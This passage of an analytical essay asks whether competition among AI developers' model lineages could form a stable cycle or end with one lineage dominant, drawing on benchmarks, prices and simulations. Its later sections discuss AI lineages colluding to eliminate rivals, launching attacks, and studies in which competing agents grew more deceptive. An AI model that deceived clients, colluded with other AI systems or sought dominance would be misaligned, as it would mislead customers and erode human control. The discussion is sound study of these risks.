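Trade-offs between models on sale today don't stop a developer from improving everything in its next release. Developers did this several times in the fall of 2026.

Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, describes a release that improved capability, price and speed together. Fable 5.2 scored higher than Fable 5.1 on a range of tests, cost 20 percent less per token and, according to Anthropic, produced text up to 30 percent faster.

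OpenAI did something similar within a week. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that the new model scored 4 points more than its predecessor. Cost per task fell 31 percent, from $1.05 to $0.72, and the guessing rate fell from 60 to 54 percent. But the new model produced 10 to 30 percent more text, which could make it slower.

A lower price per token doesn't always make a job cheaper, because a newer model may use more tokens. Claude Fable 5.1 cost 20 percent more per task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut one of its prices by three quarters. A newer model can also be worse at some tasks. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol overall but 3 points lower as a coding agent, mostly because it was more likely to leave key facts out of its answers.

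Even so, the fourth premise is doubtful if it requires trade-offs to prevent broad improvement. On the PerfArena puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra clearly dominated the company's GPT-5.5. It got more programs right, wrote them in three fifths of the time and cost less per working program, even at the corrected price. Its programs also ran faster.

More computing power could explain much of this, since it can improve a model on every axis at once. For example, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that Google DeepMind attributed an unusually high score for its Gemini 4 Argon model partly to more computing power.

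### How long the leads have lasted

A single lineage can take over only if it improves faster than all the others. First place on Artificial Analysis' index kept changing, which suggests that no lineage had done this by November 2026.

In September, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 on an older edition of the Artificial Analysis index. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current edition on October 27, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57, and Google's best model scored 50. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place before the end of the month, and Anthropic took it back on November 9 with Fable 5.2. OpenAI moved up to second about a week later. Google soon followed with Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis (2026) found slightly more capable than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 17 percent cheaper per task.

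Google's lead therefore lasted about two weeks at most. In the earlier lead-time calculation, a growth advantage of 0.2 a month for half a month would raise a lineage's share from 25 percent to only about 27 percent. These leads were among public models, and a developer might have a much larger lead with a model it has not released.

AI could make the leads longer by speeding up the research of whoever has the best AI. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Readers cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most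 informative.

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, according to Decrypt. AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But at the end of November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

The two reports use different measures, so they don't show that Anthropic was progressing faster than Google DeepMind. If two developers started level and one progressed twice as fast, then after six months the slower one would need another six months to reach the level the faster one had already reached. After a year, it would need another year. The balance could fail this way even if neither developer made a mistake.

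### What helps rivals catch up

*Distillation*, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, lets a follower acquire some of the leader's abilities without repeating all of its research. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters cites an unnamed American official who said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

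The size of the gap between models depends on the test. When Artificial Analysis changed its index in October, the leading model's advantage over the best *open-weight* model, one that anyone can download and run, grew from 3 points to 12, though the models themselves had not changed. The new edition relies more on private questions and answers, which are harder for developers to train for, and that may be part of the reason. Public tests could therefore make trailing models look closer to the leader than they are.

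Distillation may help several lineages survive, but it doesn't favour a rock-paper-scissors cycle. A follower that copies the leader becomes more like it, and Cebra and Strang's theory predicts that similar competitors usually form a hierarchy. Copying also tends to leave the follower slightly behind the leader, though the follower may be able to offer nearly the same abilities at a lower price.

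Prices have also fallen quickly. In late September, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.1 Sol scored within a point of GPT-6 Astra at less than a quarter of the cost per task. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15 percent of the cost. All three are OpenAI models, but rival companies undercut each other too. Meta's Muse Ember scored 36, the same as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, at a third of the cost per task.

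If an ability becomes this cheap within months, a leader has little time to profit as its only provider. But falling prices can also favour the leader. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results with fewer output tokens, and a company that can improve quality while cutting costs leaves less room for rivals that compete on price.

### The missing record of displacement

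Evidence of a cycle among AI lineages would have to show a cheap or well-defended lineage taking customers or chips from a more capable one, then losing them to a third lineage that the capable one could beat. No record described here shows even the first two steps. Test scores, votes and prices indicate which model a customer might choose, but not how many copies each developer is running or whose copies replaced whose. Monthly figures for each developer's use of computing power would be much better evidence, particularly if they also showed where departing customers went.

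In the clearest cases of replacement, a newer model from the same lineage took the older model's place. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after a week, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* now directs readers to GPT-6.2 Astra.

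## Differences between organisms and AI systems that affect cycles

A developer can replace its own model with a better one, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Sol, but a strain of bacteria can't deliberately replace itself with a better strain, copy a rival, or spare a rival because it expects to need it later. Most of these differences make a lasting cycle among AI lineages less likely, although some help several lineages survive in other ways.

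### One owner with several strategies

In the toxin experiments, each strain depended on one strategy, but a developer can sell a capable model and a cheap one at the same time. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the company's most capable models in October, and Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) added the cheap Muse Ember four weeks later. The table gives measurements from Artificial Analysis' *Meta*, with each model at its highest effort setting.

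| Model | Capability score | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | 44 | $6.95 | 18.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37 | $2.39 | 15.1 |
| Muse Ember | 36 | $0.14 | 4.2 |

Ember is the cheapest and fastest of the three models, so Meta needs only two models to cover capability, cost and speed. If the model ahead on more of these wins, Ember beats the other two and Spark 1.3 beats Wonder, so the three form a hierarchy.

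The models also help one another, unlike strains of bacteria that poison each other. According to TrustList's product listing *Muse Ember*, Meta says it used Muse Wonder Full, one of its two most capable models, to train Ember. The founder of the coding company Cline recommends Ember as a *subagent*, a model that does parts of a larger job for another AI system. A customer might therefore pay to use an expensive model and a cheap one together.

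Common ownership helps strategies survive, because profits from one model can support another through a bad period. Male lizards that can become either blue or yellow have a similar advantage. But strategies can persist without multipolarity. If Meta's models were the only ones left, customers could switch among them forever while a single company controlled them all.

But Meta's rivals also sell ranges of models. Meta compares Ember with Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, small models from companies that sell much larger ones too. If several developers each cover the whole range, a change in what customers want is less likely to ruin any of them. That would be good for multipolarity, but it would make the developers alike, and a cycle needs each of them to have a different weakness.

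### Copying a rival's strengths

A sensitive bacterium can become resistant through a mutation, but it rarely acquires a rival's whole strategy. AI developers, by contrast, can study a rival's product, hire its staff or train on its outputs. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects companies with less capable AI designs to copy more capable ones, and gives web browsers as an example of such copying. Microsoft still makes a browser, but it has abandoned its old approach. It issued the last version of Internet Explorer in 2022 and moved to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

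Copying a single strength can break a cycle. In the earlier four-lineage example, A lost to B and was weakest on defence. If A copies D's defence score of 4 and keeps its other scores, it draws with B and beats both C and D, so no rival can beat it. If all four lineages copy every strength from one another, each scores 4 on every axis and every contest is a draw. They might all survive, but no cycle would restrain a lineage that later gained an advantage.

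In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the most profitable agents in a market are repeatedly copied. The 20 agents in each run used the same language model but had different written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, the agents solved an arithmetic problem and earned 100 units of currency for any answer. In one market they lost 500 units for a wrong answer, and in another they paid one unit per token of output. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new agent that had an altered copy of the instructions used by one of the five most profitable survivors.

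Agents that wrote more tokens were usually more accurate, but each market pushed the whole population towards one end of this trade-off between accuracy and low cost. Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent in the market with fines and fell from 37 to 10 percent in the market that charged for tokens.

In eight of the ten runs with token charges, all the final agents descended from a single founder. Another version, which replaced and copied agents at random, replaced about as many per round, but an average of 6.7 founding families survived, compared with 1.3 under token charges. Turnover alone therefore doesn't explain the loss of diversity.

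The experiment could not have produced a rock-paper-scissors cycle, because the agents never competed directly and each market priced only one trait. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest trying a market that prices both traits. Their result still suggests that a trade-off may not preserve variety if customers care mostly about one side of it.

Some strengths are harder to copy than written instructions. A developer can't quickly match a rival's data centres or electricity supply, and secrecy can delay the copying of methods. Slow, partial copying may keep followers in business while preserving some differences, as distillation seems to have done.

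### Rivals that can see the cycle

In the engineered bacteria, the red strain caused its own defeat by killing green, the only strain that could hold back blue. An agent that understood the cycle would have left green alone. Every member of a three-way cycle faces the same situation, so if all three look far enough ahead, none of them eliminates the rival it can beat.

Restraint is probably the best reason to think that a cycle among AIs could outlast one among bacteria. It could preserve all three lineages even when the equations predict ever wider swings.

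But two rivals with foresight can also work out how to eliminate the third. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then A and B could merge and use B's advantage to eliminate C, which would leave them no competitors. B would agree only if it had some guarantee that A would not displace it afterwards.

Balance-of-power theory deals with similar bargains between states, and these don't require a cycle. Suppose three states have 40, 35 and 25 units of power, and the side with more always wins. The two largest could together destroy the smallest. If they divided its 25 units evenly, they would have 52.5 and 47.5, and the larger could then destroy the smaller, so the second state should refuse an even split. If it gets 15 of the 25 units instead, both end up with 50 and neither can beat the other. The smallest state's survival depends on whether the other two can agree on that division and trust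 each other to keep to it.

Experiments give mixed evidence about how today's language models would handle such bargains. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the models are surprisingly cooperative in games that reward self-interest, but surprisingly poor at games that require coordination. This slightly favours a truce over a joint attack, because a joint attack requires coordination, while sparing a rival requires only restraint.

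Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents bid repeatedly for shares of a resource. In a version with two agents, each earns 0.5 if both bid 0.5, but 0.9 if both bid 0.1, because they get the same shares for less money. Agents told to think only about the current round ended up bidding high. Others learned to keep their bids low, but the researchers had explained to them why low bids would help everyone and advised them to punish a rival that took advantage.

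That cooperation was fragile. In larger groups, it required every agent to see what each of the others had bid, not just the total. The weight that agents gave to their rivals' profits dropped almost to zero after a rival broke the pattern, and it shrank as the last round approached. These findings suggest that a truce among AI lineages would be hard to sustain, because developers keep much of their strength secret and a lineage about to eliminate its last serious rival is effectively in the final round.

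*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that stronger models can make the collective outcome worse when resources are limited. Most experiments use two players, so there is little direct evidence about alliances. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes the formation of larger groups as conspicuously missing from the research.

### Rules that change before the cycle turns

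A biological cycle can repeat because each type keeps beating the same rival. Among AI lineages, a new training method or a cheaper chip can change which lineage beats which before one cycle is complete. In the earlier calculation, a leader needed about six months to double its share, but Google's lead in the fall of 2026 lasted two weeks at most. At that pace, the leader could change a dozen times before one lineage displaced another.

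Frequent changes can keep several lineages alive for a while, but they don't help rare lineages recover as a stable cycle does. Suppose a coin toss every six months decides which of two lineages of equal size will grow faster by 0.2 a month. Each toss multiplies the winner's size relative to the loser's by about 3.3. After 25 tosses, or twelve and a half years, there is a 42 percent chance that one lineage has won at least five more tosses than the other and is therefore at least 400 times as large.

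*Complex competitive systems and competitive thermodynamics* (Klimenko, 2013) describes a pattern called the *leaping cycle*. A new group emerges, leaps into a dominant position, declines and often collapses, and then another new group takes its place. Unlike an ordinary cycle, which returns to the same states, a leaping cycle replaces old competitors with new ones.

This pattern appeared in a simulation of 64,000 particles that moved around a plane and competed with their neighbours. Each particle had three properties that always added up to 1. When two particles competed, the one with the lower value on at least two properties won, and the loser became a randomly altered copy of the winner. This rule resembles the one in the four-lineage example, and the fixed total acts like a fixed budget.

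Particles of one colour dominated the plane for long periods. Green's dominance, for example, weakened until it collapsed at about step 82,000, and after a period of chaotic competition, red took over just before step 86,000. The rules of the simulation never changed, but random changes to the particles kept changing which groups could beat which.

In a review, Klimenko explains that a dominant group adapts to the competitors it currently faces and can become vulnerable to absent ones. Klimenko compares this to a company whose managers follow every procedure while its products get worse. An AI lineage might likewise stop maintaining its defences once no rival can attack it.

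If AI competition followed this pattern, no lineage would dominate forever, but the world would spend long periods with a single dominant power. The simulation also makes new challengers unusually likely, because a random change can produce any combination of properties at any time and the fixed total prevents any particle from being better than another on all three. But an AI lineage that controlled most of the world's chips could have a much bigger budget than its challengers, and could stop them from training at all.

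The same work contains a more hopeful argument for cycles. Competition first removes competitors with weaknesses that everyone can exploit. The survivors have weaknesses that only some rivals can exploit, so cycles become more common over time. Klimenko describes a system in which competitors improve together along one axis while cycling on the others, and the cycling can continue after the improvement reaches its limit. But this requires the improvement to spread to everyone, and a lineage that kept it to itself could end the cycle.

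### What a cycle would mean for people

Even a lasting cycle might leave people unsafe. If "stable" means only that no lineage disappears, a stable cycle would rule out a permanent singleton but could still allow periods when one lineage has nearly as much control as a singleton would. In May and Leonard's model, each period of dominance can last twice as long as the one before, and people mistreated during a long period would gain little from knowing that it would eventually end.

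Shares of power often swing widely in cycles, though steady shares would be more useful to people. Each swing could force hospitals and banks to move their work to a different lineage. A lineage that expected to lose nearly all its computers might also take risks that a more secure one would avoid, including launching an attack.

Peace is the least certain of the three. Hendrycks warns that arms races among AIs could leave them in perpetual conflict, much as the struggle between predators and prey produces claws and armour without making either better off. Competition could also change the AIs themselves. Natural selection needs variation among competitors, some resemblance between each version and the next, and differences in how fast they spread. Hendrycks argues that AIs will meet all three conditions. He expects selection to produce *selfish* AIs, meaning ones that spread at others' expense,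 whether or not they intend to. For example, an AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will often do better.

A few experiments suggest that competition can make AI systems more deceptive or less accurate. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for contracts from a client that could see only what they claimed about themselves. When the agents could revise their strategies after a contest, they tended to become more deceptive, even where honest strategies could still succeed. One model that was permitted to deceive raised its win rate from 12 to 56 percent after a single revision, and it made more false claims. The client was a language model, and a human buyer might have been harder to fool. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that training models to sell more in a simulation raised sales by 6.3 percent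 and deceptive marketing by 14 percent. In the market that charged for tokens, wrong answers became common, although nobody rewarded them, because they cost little to produce.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the comparison with natural selection, arguing that people select AI systems for being useful, which makes them submissive and inclined to flatter, not selfish or eager to dominate. On this view, the larger danger is that they will confirm unrealistic beliefs. Hendrycks agrees that usefulness helps an AI spread, but points out that appearing useful can help too.

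The disagreement depends partly on who does the selecting. If lineages displace one another by winning customers, people have some control over which traits spread, at least where they can check the results. If lineages displace one another through sabotage instead, customers have no control, and selection favours traits that make an attacker effective. A cycle could also keep this selection going indefinitely, whereas a singleton might end it.

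The best reply in defence of cycles is that each lineage would have at least one rival able to displace it, so none could do entirely as it liked. That threat would limit a lineage's power, but wouldn't necessarily improve its treatment of people. A lineage that served people well would be just as easy to displace as one that harmed them, unless people still controlled something the lineages needed, such as money, electricity or chips, and could use it to favour the better one.
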